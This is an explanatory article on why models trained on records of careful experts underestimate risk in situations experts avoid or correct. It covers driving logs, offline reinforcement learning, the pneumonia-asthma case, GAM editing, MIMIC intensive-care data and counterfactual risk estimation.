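# Why models trained on careful experts misjudge the situations experts avoid

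## How careful behaviour shapes the training record

Machine-learning systems in medicine, driving and robotics often learn from records of what competent people did. These records leave out much of what makes the work dangerous, because competent people avoid dangerous situations and usually correct those that arise anyway. For example, if a driver always brakes in time, her car's log may record hundreds of pedestrians stepping off the kerb, all of them unhurt. The log doesn't show what would have happened if she hadn't braked, so a model that learns from it what happens when a pedestrian steps out will learn that the pedestrian is unhurt.

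Real driving records show a weaker version of this pattern. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) reports on 241 drivers whose cars carried cameras and sensors for about two million miles. The instruments recorded 82 crashes, including contacts as minor as a bumped kerb, 761 near-crashes that took a rapid and severe manoeuvre to escape, and 8,295 milder incidents that still required evasive action. Even among these ordinary drivers, about 99 in 100 events ended without contact. The datasets used in self-driving research are probably more lopsided. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the drivers and safety operators who collect them resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so a risky scene in the log almost always ends safely.

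### Terms

A *state* is a decision-maker's situation as described by the recorded variables, such as a car's speed and its distance from a pedestrian, or a patient's age, temperature and blood test results. The *expert policy* is the rule, usually unwritten, by which the competent people in the data choose their actions. *Coverage* is the set of states and actions that occur in the training data, and an *unvisited state* is one outside the coverage because experts avoid it.

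*Underlying risk* is the chance of a bad outcome if the expert did not intervene. *Observed risk* is the chance of a bad outcome in the records, after whatever the expert did. When effective intervention lowers the observed risk below the underlying risk, the difference is *masked risk*.

Several kinds of model learn from such records. An *imitation policy* chooses the action the expert would have chosen. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind, fits a model directly from recorded states to recorded actions. A *reward model* scores how good a state, action or outcome is. A *value function* estimates the total future reward from a state under a given policy. A *world model* predicts what will happen next, given the current state and a candidate action. In a self-driving car, it may generate the next few seconds of camera video for each path the car could take. *Offline reinforcement learning*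 means learning a policy from a fixed dataset, without trying actions in the world. A common safeguard in offline reinforcement learning is *pessimism*, which means giving low estimated value to states or actions the data do not cover.

### States that nobody entered

Suppose hikers cross a headland to reach a hut, and their tracks are the training data. Each step subtracts one point, so the value of a state is minus the number of steps left. The short route runs along the cliff, and a hiker *d* metres from the edge has 20 + 2*d* steps left. No hiker has come closer than 3 metres to the edge.

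Two value functions, V and W, can agree on every state the hikers recorded and still differ at the edge. V is the straight line −(20 + 2*d*) right up to the edge. W follows the same line from 3 metres outward but drops steeply closer in, reaching −1,000 at the edge to account for the fall. Both give −40 at 10 metres and −26 at 3 metres. At the edge V gives −20, its highest value on the headland, so a robot that seeks high values under V will walk there. Anyone who knows about cliffs can tell which function is right, but the tracks don't contain that knowledge.

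Luo, Xu and Ma (2019) point out in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling* that an expert could plan to do anything in the states she never reaches without changing her performance. Her policy is therefore not uniquely defined in those states, and neither is the value function that depends on it.

Where a model has no data to constrain its answer, it extrapolates, and how it extrapolates depends on the model. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier work showing that a neural network built from ReLU units, a very common type, computes a function made of linear pieces and extends the outermost piece indefinitely. V behaves this way. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern for complex inputs such as images and text. Across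 eight datasets, as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to drift towards the best constant guess made without using the input, which is roughly the training average. Both findings can hold, because the ReLU result concerns the limit far out along a straight line, while Kang and colleagues tested inputs such as corrupted photographs and unfamiliar text. They also found exceptions and do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs.

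The drift towards the average may be the bigger safety problem of the two. If one in a hundred recorded scenes ended badly, such a network would estimate the risk in a dangerous situation missing from the record at about 1%. An absurd estimate might prompt someone to check it, but 1% looks like an ordinary forecast.

### Dangers that somebody always dealt with

Masked risk arises where data are plentiful. For example, a hospital may have records of thousands of patients similar to the one being treated, all with known outcomes. Dyagilev and Saria (2015) explain in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* that if staff consistently treat a group of high-risk patients in time, those patients never suffer the adverse event, and an algorithm that learns from outcomes will score their symptoms as low-risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana,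 Lou and colleagues, discusses the best-known instance, the finding that asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients from death.

The arithmetic is short. Let *t* be the share of a group that gets treatment, *r1* the group's risk if treated and *r0* its risk if untreated. Then, provided that the treated and untreated members of the group are otherwise alike:

observed risk = *t*·*r1* + (1 − *t*)·*r0*

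Subtracting this from *r0* gives the masked risk, *t*·(*r0* − *r1*). It grows with how often experts intervene and how much intervening lowers the risk, so the records understate danger most where care is most reliable. An invented example with two groups of patients shows how large the understatement can be.

| | Risk if untreated (*r0*) | Risk if treated (*r1*) | Share treated (*t*) | Observed risk | Masked risk |
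|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 8% | 95% | 9.1% | 20.9 points |
| Group B | 12% | 6% | 20% | 10.8% | 1.2 points |

For group A the sum is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 30% = 9.1%, and for group B it is 0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 12% = 10.8%. Without treatment, group A's risk is two and a half times group B's, but group A looks safer in the records. This reversal occurs once doctors treat more than about 87% of group A.

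Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients in each group now uses a model trained on these records to decide who gets treatment, and treats only the group with the higher score. Bad outcomes fall from 108 to 60 in Group B, which gets the treatment, but rise from 91 to 300 in Group A, which loses it.

The untreated patients in group A, one in twenty, could be used to estimate *r0* if doctors had chosen them at random. More likely the doctors had reasons (this patient seemed mild, that one too frail for the drug), and the recorded variables may not include those reasons. If doctors treat everyone, *t* is 1, *r0* drops out of the formula, and any value of it fits the records equally well. The records then cover the state but not the combination of that state with no treatment, which is the same problem as at the cliff edge. Here, though, a model that ignores treatment does not have to extrapolate.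 It has many outcomes for this state, nearly all of them good, so it will predict a low risk with high statistical confidence.

### More records from the same experts

More data of the same kind corrects neither error. Another ten thousand hikers would add ten thousand tracks, all of them at least 3 metres from the edge. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) gives a small example on an 8-by-8 grid with some unsafe squares. The algorithm learned from 10,000 expert demonstrations to give the goal area a high reward, but it scored the unsafe squares much like the harmless ones around them. More data would help if the experts sometimes made mistakes, but only in proportion to how often they did.

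When risk is masked, a larger sample arguably makes matters worse. An estimate from 1,000 patients in group A would put the observed risk at 9.1% with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, and a careful analyst would decline to rank the two groups from so few patients. With a million patients in each group, the standard error shrinks to about 0.03 points and the wrong ranking appears statistically certain. The estimate converges on 9.1%, but the risk relevant to withholding treatment is 30%. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, argue that the problem is causal and that neither larger datasets nor more flexible algorithms resolve it.

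*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes an attempt to use simulation to estimate the risk that human interventions hide. When a trained operator takes over from one of Waymo's self-driving cars, the company simulates the next few seconds as though nobody had intervened and checks whether a collision would have followed. The simulation starts from what the car and other road users actually did up to that moment, which makes it more realistic than a wholly synthetic scene. However, everything after the takeover is still a prediction, and any errors in it carry over into the estimated risk.

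### Why an ordinary test does not reveal the error

Developers normally check a model on a held-out test set, which is data they set aside before training. If the test set comes from the same experts, it has the same gaps and the same interventions. V and W both score perfectly on held-out hikers. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents this problem in practice, in fields from medical imaging to language processing, where one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use.

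For masked risk, the test favours the wrong model. A model that gives group A a risk of 9.1% will match the test set exactly, while one that correctly gives the untreated risk of 30% will appear to overestimate it more than threefold. In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) used simulated patients to show that a sound model of untreated risk appears to predict too many bad outcomes when some people in the test data receive an effective treatment. In *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference*, Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2025) compared several ways of choosing between models for estimating an intervention's effect, and found that the usual measure, mean squared error on the outcome, performed worst.

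A simulation by Dyagilev and Saria gives some idea of the size of the problem. They simulated a disease in which either temperature or white blood cell count rises until the patient dies or is treated, and trained a standard statistical model (logistic regression) to predict death. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who dies above one who survives. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

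| Treatment in the training data | Treatment in the test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature, 10% | High temperature, 10% | 0.978 |
| High temperature, 10% | None | 0.963 |
| High temperature, 30% | None | 0.769 |
| High temperature, 30% | High white cell count, 30% | 0.510 |

The percentages are the probability that a patient in a severe state gets treatment. Light treatment in the training data did little damage to the score, but heavier treatment did a lot, and the score became nearly worthless when the test hospital treated the other symptom. Dyagilev and Saria report no run in which both the training and test hospitals treated high temperature at the 30% rate, so the exact drop from a matched test is unknown. Still, a developer who tested the score only under the training hospital's habits would have had no warning of the result in the last row.

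### Right about the record, wrong for the decision

The 9.1% figure is still the correct risk for a group A patient whose doctors will go on treating 95% of such patients. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) distinguish the risk under the treatment practice in the data from the risk if treatment never starts, and warn that mistaking one for the other can lead to undertreatment. As van Amsterdam and colleagues put it, the forecast assumes that "we will keep making the same treatment decisions as we always did". A model meant to guide treatment is supposed to change those decisions, so its predictions can be wrong for the new decisions even if they are correct under the recorded practice.

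Checking the model again once it is in use does not reliably expose the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients predicted to live longest. The model correctly predicts short survival for people with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die sooner than before. Their deaths fit the model's predictions, and its ability to distinguish short survivors from long ones improves.

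A model is calibrated if its predicted frequencies match the actual ones. In the simple setting they analyse, a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated in use only if, for every group, the treatment did not change or made no difference to the outcome. A model that is calibrated both on the old data and in use has therefore not changed any group's outcomes. In the two-group example, calibration would fail because the model would predict a rate of 9.1% for group A and the actual rate would be 30%, but the hospital would learn this from 209 additional bad outcomes.

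Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reasonably defend ordinary prediction models against the charge that they are futile or harmful unless they are causal. Risk under current care is the right quantity for finding people who do badly despite that care and might benefit from something extra. A hospital with money for one more nurse, and no plan to withdraw care from anyone, would have some reason to look at group B first.

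## Pneumonia and intensive-care patients who look safe because they were treated

The best-known case of masked risk comes from a mid-1990s project to reduce the cost of treating pneumonia. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) puts the cost of a hospital stay in the United States at $7,517 in 1994, and the cost of treatment at home at no more than $421. Doctors and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted a model that would identify patients who could safely stay at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the model as an aid for physicians who are unsure whether to admit a patient. The project's clinicians thought the death rate among patients classified as low-risk should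 be only about 1%.

The main dataset covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used 46 features of each patient, including age, blood pressure, other illnesses, laboratory results and X-ray findings. All the patients were inpatients, so the data included nobody whom a doctor had sent home instead of admitting. The team knew this was a weakness, but they assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They expected to evaluate the models later as aids to real decisions. A trial that randomly chose who went home would have given better data, but they considered it unethical because some severely ill people would have gone without the hospital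 care they needed.

The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the 30% of test patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. Over most of the range relevant to sending patients home, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

### The asthma rule

One of the eight methods learned if-then rules. For example, one rule classed patients under 23 as low-risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level, and another classed anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60 as high-risk. The method also produced an unexpected rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

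Caruana and colleagues made the rule famous in 2015. They wrote that hospitals usually admitted asthma patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their risk of dying fell below the general population's. Caruana, who had trained neural networks for the project, gave a more tentative explanation in a conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). He said the doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. They told him that most asthma patients were "probably" admitted at once, possibly to intensive care, and that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. Neither account gives intensive-care admission rates for patients with and without asthma, so the explanation rests on the doctors' judgement.

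The neural networks were the most accurate models, but the team decided against using them on patients. If the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks almost certainly had too. The team knew several ways to correct that pattern, but worried that a network might contain similar ones that nobody could see. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the whole effect was in one visible weight that anyone could change.

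This choice probably reduced accuracy by less than the usual figures suggest. Caruana and colleagues give an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, but those figures come from a second, smaller dataset that Cooper and colleagues analysed in 2005. On that dataset, logistic regression's AUC fell from 0.828 with 1,200 training patients to 0.774 with 1,601, perhaps because of how the procedure selected variables. The rule learner scored 0.851 and the network 0.863, not a statistically significant difference. In the larger dataset of 14,199 patients, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

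### How a generalized additive model works

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a kind of model that is both accurate and readable. A generalized additive model, or GAM, is an extension of logistic regression. Both work with the log-odds of death, which is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of death. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so each feature's effect is a straight line. A GAM replaces each line with a curve of any shape:

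log-odds of death = *b* + *f1*(age) + *f2*(asthma) + *f3*(heart rate) + …

Training starts from the constant *b*, which gives every patient the same risk. The algorithm then takes one feature, fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, and adds the result to that feature's curve. It does this for each feature in turn and cycles through all of them many times. Caruana and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the curves and used their spread as error bars. They then let the algorithm add terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, whose joint effect the separate curves had missed. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which brought the model to 56 terms. The extended model is called a GA2M.

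Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value raises a patient's risk and a negative value lowers it. A value of +1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, which raises the risk of an otherwise average patient from 10.9% to about 25%. Because the terms are added together, a doctor can inspect, change or delete one without altering the others.

| Model | AUC on 4,352 test patients |
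|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

*GAM Changer* (2021), which presents a tool for editing such models, reports a similar comparison on the pneumonia data, with an AUC of 0.853 for a GAM and 0.850 for XGBoost, a form of boosted trees. The readable model is therefore no less accurate on this problem. But the test patients, like the training patients, were all inpatients, so correcting the asthma term would, if anything, lower the AUC.

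### Asthma, lung disease and chest pain

The GA2M learned the asthma pattern again, along with two similar patterns in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, and they recommended investigating before removing or editing the terms. In a 2017 talk, Caruana described the same pattern for heart disease. The project had missed the additional patterns in the 1990s because the rule learner produced no rules about them.

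*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) fitted GAMs to the same data. In these models, a history of chest pain lowered the predicted odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. For a patient otherwise at the average risk of 10.9%, the predicted risk falls to below 7.9% with chest pain, to 8.9% with asthma and to 9.1% with chronic lung disease. The reductions persisted across different model classes and fitting algorithms, so they are unlikely to be caused by the use of GAMs.

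The 1997 list of variables includes a count of each patient's chronic diseases, and asthma is one of the ten diseases counted. The GA2M's curve for this count rises slowly between one disease and three. Asthma therefore lowers a patient's predicted risk through its own term and probably raises it slightly through the count, so the 20% is not the full difference that asthma makes to the prediction.

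The 1997 list has pleuritic chest pain instead of "history of chest pain". Pleuritic pain is a sharp pain on breathing that can be a symptom of the pneumonia itself. If this is the same variable, the low risk may have little to do with how hospitals treat people with a history of heart trouble. The pain might bring people to hospital early, or it might be recorded mainly for patients alert enough to complain of it.

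In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. He gave no count to support this, but it is believable given that one model had three or four suspicious terms out of 56.

### Five ways to repair the model

Caruana and colleagues mention five repairs for the asthma pattern. The simplest is to delete the asthma term from the finished GAM. Patients with asthma then get the same prediction as otherwise similar patients without it, so the prediction in the example above rises from 8.9% to 10.9%. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes making this edit to the pneumonia model with a physician's help, and calls it conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. The edit is conservative in that it changes little, but it may not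 be cautious for the patient, because if asthma is dangerous without hospital care, the edited model still underestimates the danger.

A doctor could instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but would have to choose by how much. A value of +0.5 would put the example patient's risk at 16.7%, and +1 would put it at 24.9%. Both agree with the medical view that asthma is a serious risk factor, and nothing in the records favours either. The edit also adds the same amount for everyone with asthma, whether their last attack was in childhood or last week.

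The remaining repairs require retraining the model, and they also work for neural networks. One is to remove asthma from the features. Caruana rejects this in a later talk, and it can fail completely because the features also include a count of how many of the ten diseases a patient has. Subtracting the number of other diseases she has from that count shows whether she has asthma. The subtraction is a sum of terms, so even a simple additive model could reproduce the old asthma effect exactly. Removing the count as well would help, but features such as wheezing would still carry some of the information. The pattern would also be harder to find, because no term would be labeled asthma.

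Another option is to leave patients with asthma out of the training data. The data then contains no evidence about them, which turns a masked risk into an unvisited state. In the 1997 neural network, for example, the asthma input would be 0 for every training patient. Training would never adjust the weights on that input, so they would keep their random starting values. Entering a 1 for a new patient with asthma would shift her prediction by an arbitrary amount. Entering a 0 avoids this but treats her as someone without asthma, which has the same drawback as deleting the term.

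The last repair is to relabel every patient with asthma as having died. Caruana and colleagues note that this conflates receiving care with dying. It might work well as a safety override, since the model would recommend admitting nearly everyone with asthma. But the model's output for these patients would no longer be a probability of anything, and it couldn't distinguish mild cases from grave ones. Some of the artificial deaths would also raise the predicted risk of death for people who resemble asthma patients, such as those who wheeze.

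A milder form of relabelling seems more defensible. In their 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. Of the 79 dire outcomes in their test set, 45 did not involve death. A patient who nearly died and was rescued is therefore recorded as having a bad outcome, so the label captures some of the risk that good care hides. It misses that risk when treatment started early enough to prevent the crisis.

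Even after these repairs, the model still predicts everyone else's risk of dying *with* hospital care. Asthma attracted attention because the model linked it to lower risk when people expected higher, but the data understate the risk that any patient who benefits from being in hospital would face without that care.

### How treatment bends a risk curve

Lengerich and colleagues extended the argument from yes-or-no conditions to laboratory values. Doctors often start or intensify treatment when a measurement passes a round number. In an invented example, a patient's untreated risk of death is five percentage points for each unit of some substance in the blood, and treatment brings the risk to 12% whatever the level. The best policy is to treat everyone above 2.4 units, where the untreated risk reaches 12%. If doctors wait until 3.5 units, the observed risk climbs to 17.5% and then drops abruptly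 to 12%.

If doctors follow the threshold loosely, the drop becomes a slope. Suppose they treat nobody at 3 units, half of patients at 4 and everyone at 5. The observed risk then rises to about 16% and falls back to 12%, so very ill patients look safer than moderately ill ones. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases like these, combining four assumptions about how treatment helps (for example, by capping the risk or by reducing the substance itself) with strict or loose use of a threshold. The simulations produced both jumps and reversals, so treatment can create such shapes, but this doesn't establish that it created any particular one in a real hospital.

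Treatment may explain several patterns in the pneumonia data. Risk rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure falls below 80. Risk drops once creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, exceeds 5 mg/dL, even though such levels indicate advanced kidney trouble. An automated system that relied on this pattern might give these patients low priority.

### Two tests for traces of treatment

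Lengerich and colleagues devised two automatic tests for these shapes, one for jumps and one for reversals. Both start from a GAM built with decision trees. Its curves consist of many small steps, so they can show a sudden change that a smoother model would blur.

The test for a jump takes one step in a curve and makes a second version of the curve, with a straight line joining the points on either side of the step. It then compares how well the two versions account for the patients' actual outcomes:

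*T* = log-likelihood with the step − log-likelihood with the straight line

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the deaths and survivals that occurred. A large positive *T* means that a sudden change explains the outcomes better than a gradual one. Refitting the model on resampled patients gives a range for *T*. This range matters because a step will usually match the data it was fitted to slightly better than a line does, even if the step is only noise.

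The test for a reversal computes the slope between neighbouring points along the curve and looks for places where the slope changes sign. Lengerich and colleagues count only peaks, where the risk rises and then falls, because valleys often have ordinary causes. The curve for body temperature, for example, has a valley because both very low and very high temperatures are dangerous.

Neither test would have flagged asthma, because a yes-or-no feature has only two points and so no curve that could show a jump or a peak. Someone has to know already that asthma should raise risk to notice the error. The tests would also miss a treatment that lowered risk smoothly across a feature's whole range.

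### Three snapshots of intensive care

The pneumonia data are old, so Lengerich and colleagues also examined three successive versions of MIMIC, a widely used collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The versions contained 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays by intensive-care patients.

Some of the odd shapes had faded over time. In the oldest version, risk rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another indicator of kidney function, went from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then levelled off. The rise was much smaller in newer versions. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 had also smoothed out, although one at 80 remained. These changes favour medical practice as the explanation, since human biology did not change between the datasets. However, the mix of patients and the way staff recorded their condition may also have changed.

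Other reversals persisted or grew. In all three versions, the risk of death rose as blood sodium climbed above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, but began to fall at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest version, risk was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that, a stronger reversal than in the previous version. The peak is at about 3.5 mg/dL, which is also a cut-off in two standard scores for assessing intensive-care patients.

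The newest version, MIMIC-IV, also records treatments, so Lengerich and colleagues could check whether treatment changed at the same lab values as the risk. Water and electrolyte replacement became more common at the sodium level where the risk began to fall. Continuous renal replacement therapy, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock, became sharply more common at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues infer that patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit if doctors offered this kind of care more widely.

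The records show that doctors treated these patients differently, which no one has shown for asthma in the pneumonia data. But the proposal to extend the treatment needs more support. Some people with very high creatinine have lived with kidney failure for years on regular dialysis, while a moderately raised level may mean that the kidneys are suddenly failing along with other organs. Patients with sudden failure could die more often even if both groups received the same care, and earlier blood filtering might not save them. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies could establish a causal link between treatment thresholds and outcomes.

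### Other reasons why asthma patients might look safe

Intensive treatment is one of several possible explanations for the asthma pattern, and the risk to a patient the model would send home depends on which is right. Sending asthma patients home removes their protection if they survive because of intensive care. If they survive because they seek help early, they may keep most of that advantage at home, provided they still get antibiotics promptly. Researchers can't separate these two effects using the records of the 1980s patients unless the records show how long each person had been ill before coming to hospital.

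Admission decisions could produce the same pattern even if hospital care made no difference. Suppose doctors admit everyone who has both asthma and pneumonia as a precaution, but admit other pneumonia patients only when they are seriously ill. The admitted asthma patients will then be less ill on average. A GAM adjusts for the differences in illness that its 46 features capture, but not for other signs of illness that doctors notice at the bedside.

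The way the database recorded asthma may also help explain why patients with asthma appeared to have a lower death rate. Cooper and colleagues explain in the 1997 study that the database stored both normal and missing values as zero. "No asthma" therefore means either that the patient did not have asthma or that the chart did not mention it. People who arrive confused or close to death can't give a full medical history, so some of them may have been counted in the "no asthma" group, raising its death rate. Caruana and colleagues found clear signs of this coding in the heart-rate data, where 91% of patients have a value of zero and none has a value between 40 and 120.

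Studies of other illnesses suggest that intensive care does not fully explain the lower death rate among patients with asthma. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports on 2,469 people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Direct admission to intensive care can't explain this difference, because all the patients were in intensive care. However, the figures are not adjusted for age or severity, and doctors may have admitted asthma patients at an earlier stage of illness.

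Research on COVID-19 gives a similar hint. *Effect of Preexisting Asthma on the Risk of ICU Admission* covers 19 groups of patients. People with asthma had a lower death rate in 13 of the 18 groups with figures for deaths. If intensive care were the reason, their death rate should be lower mainly where they received more of it. Instead, it was lower in all three groups where they went to intensive care less often than other patients, and in only two of the eight where they went more often. It was higher in five of those eight, and the last had no figure. This looks more like a difference in how ill the patients were than an effect of treatment. But these rates are also unadjusted, and they concern a different disease, decades later.

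In *Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease*, Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues (2011) studied bacterial infections closer to the original case and found no significant difference in intensive-care admission or length of stay between patients with and without asthma. The study included only 11 patients with asthma, so it could easily have missed a difference.

The MIMIC-IV treatment records help with few of these questions. They cover what happened after patients reached intensive care, so they can't show how early people sought help or whom doctors turned away. They also can't supply what the pneumonia database didn't record. The treatment explanation is therefore fairly well supported for high sodium, plausible but incomplete for high creatinine, and still largely a clinical judgement for asthma. The case for correcting the asthma term doesn't depend on which explanation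 is right, because all of them leave the risk of sending an asthma patient home unknown.

### Seeing the error without knowing the answer

A GAM reveals a suspicious pattern only to someone who can recognise it. Asthma stood out because the pneumonia model linked it to a lower risk of death. Cancer substantially raises the predicted risk, as doctors would expect. If hospitals also took extra care of cancer patients, the cancer term would be too small, and nobody would notice by looking at it.

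Even when a doctor spots a problem, it may be unclear what the risk curve should look like. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an artefact. Editing sessions with GAM Changer straightened the curve between 81 and 87 to match the medical expectation that risk rises gradually. That is reasonable if the goal is to describe how ageing affects the body. But if older patients receive worse care, the jump is an accurate forecast for them and a reason to improve that care.

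The asthma term raises the same difficulty. An insurer forecasting deaths under the hospital care of 1987 and 1988 would want to keep its fitted value, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home would not. The curve does not show the risk at home, which has to be estimated from comparable patients who went without hospital care, or from assumptions used in place of that data.

The smaller dataset from 2005 did include some patients treated at home, so it recorded how they fared there. Doctors had treated 280 of the 686 test patients at home, and the neural network would have admitted 18 of these. Three of the 18 had a dire outcome, compared with five of the whole 280, so the network seems to have identified people who were in real danger at home. It would also have sent home 132 patients whom doctors had admitted. Cooper and colleagues could not observe how these patients would have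 fared at home, so they assumed that the outcomes would have been the same as in hospital.

They had some grounds for this assumption, since they applied it only to patients the network rated very low-risk. They also cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. But the doctors in that trial saw the prediction alongside other information, and a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous can disregard a low score.

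## Estimating the risk a patient would face without treatment

The pneumonia model predicted deaths among people in hospital, and editing its curves could not turn those predictions into the risk of staying at home. The general statistical remedy is to specify a treatment and predict the outcome under it. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) define two *potential risks* for each patient: the risk if she took the treatment (*r1* in the two-group example) and the risk if she did not (*r0*).

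A doctor may not need to know both the risk with treatment and the risk without it. If the risk without treatment is low, she can leave the patient untreated however well the treatment works. If the outlook is poor even with treatment, she may decide against it. An ordinary model gives her only a blend of the two risks.

### What the records must contain

Each patient in the records either got the treatment or did not, so one of her two possible outcomes is always missing. In *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023) set out three assumptions under which other patients' outcomes can be used to estimate the missing one.

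- *Exchangeability*: among patients with the same recorded variables, who got treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. In practice, the records must include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome.
- *Positivity*: some patients of every kind went untreated.
- *Consistency*: treatment is well defined, so "untreated" in the records means what it will mean in the new decision. The assumption fails if some of the "untreated" patients got a different drug, or got the same one at another hospital.

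An analyst can roughly check positivity by counting the untreated patients of each kind. Exchangeability is harder to check because doctors may have treated patients for reasons that nobody recorded. Someone who knows how the doctors decide has to judge whether it holds.

### Two ways to calculate the untreated risk

In group A, 950 of the 1,000 patients got treatment. If doctors had picked the 50 untreated patients at random and 15 of them died, the risk of death without treatment would be 15 in 50, or 30%.

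Suppose instead that half the group is mildly ill and half severely ill, with untreated risks of 10% and 50%. Doctors leave 40 mild patients and 10 severe ones untreated, and 4 and 5 of them die. The death rate among the untreated is then 9 in 50, or 18%, although 30% of the whole group would die if nobody got treatment. Reweighting corrects this in three steps:

1. Estimate each kind of patient's chance of going untreated. Here it is 40 in 500 (8%) for mild patients and 10 in 500 (2%) for severe ones.
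2. Weight each untreated patient by one divided by that chance. A mild patient counts as 12.5 people and a severe one as 50.
3. Add up the weighted deaths: 4 × 12.5 + 5 × 50 = 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

Outcome modelling gives the same answer. The analyst fits a model to the untreated patients only, which estimates the risk of death at 10% for mild illness and 50% for severe, and then applies it to all 1,000 patients. The model predicts 50 + 250 = 300 deaths.

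With dozens of variables, too few patients match on all of them to estimate risk by counting, so a statistical model is needed instead. In reweighting, the model predicts who gets treatment, and in outcome modelling, it predicts who dies. Either model can be wrong. Boyer and colleagues point out that the finished tool can use fewer variables than the calculation did. For example, frailty might be essential for calculating the weights but absent from the score that a doctor fills in.

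Some people who are untreated at the start of a ten-year prediction will begin treatment during it. Dropping them leaves a group that is too healthy, because people who stay untreated for ten years tend to be those whose blood pressure and cholesterol stayed good. In *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018) instead estimate each person's chance of being on or off treatment at every annual review, given their history up to then, and multiply the yearly figures to get that person's weight.

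Both calculations work only if the records include severity. Without it, the analyst gets 18%, with no sign that anything is wrong. If doctors had treated every severe patient, a regression fitted to the mild patients would still produce an estimate for the severe ones, but it would be an extrapolation, as in the cliff-edge example.

### When doctors treat almost everyone

Even in the simple case, 15 deaths among 50 untreated patients give only a rough estimate of the untreated risk. The 95% interval runs from about 17% to 43%, a margin of 13 percentage points either way. In the mild-and-severe version, the margin grows to about 16 points because half of the estimate depends on ten patients. Narrowing the margin to 3 points in the simple case would take about 900 untreated patients. Finding that many would require 18,000 records if doctors treat 95% of the group, and 90,000 if they treat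 99%.

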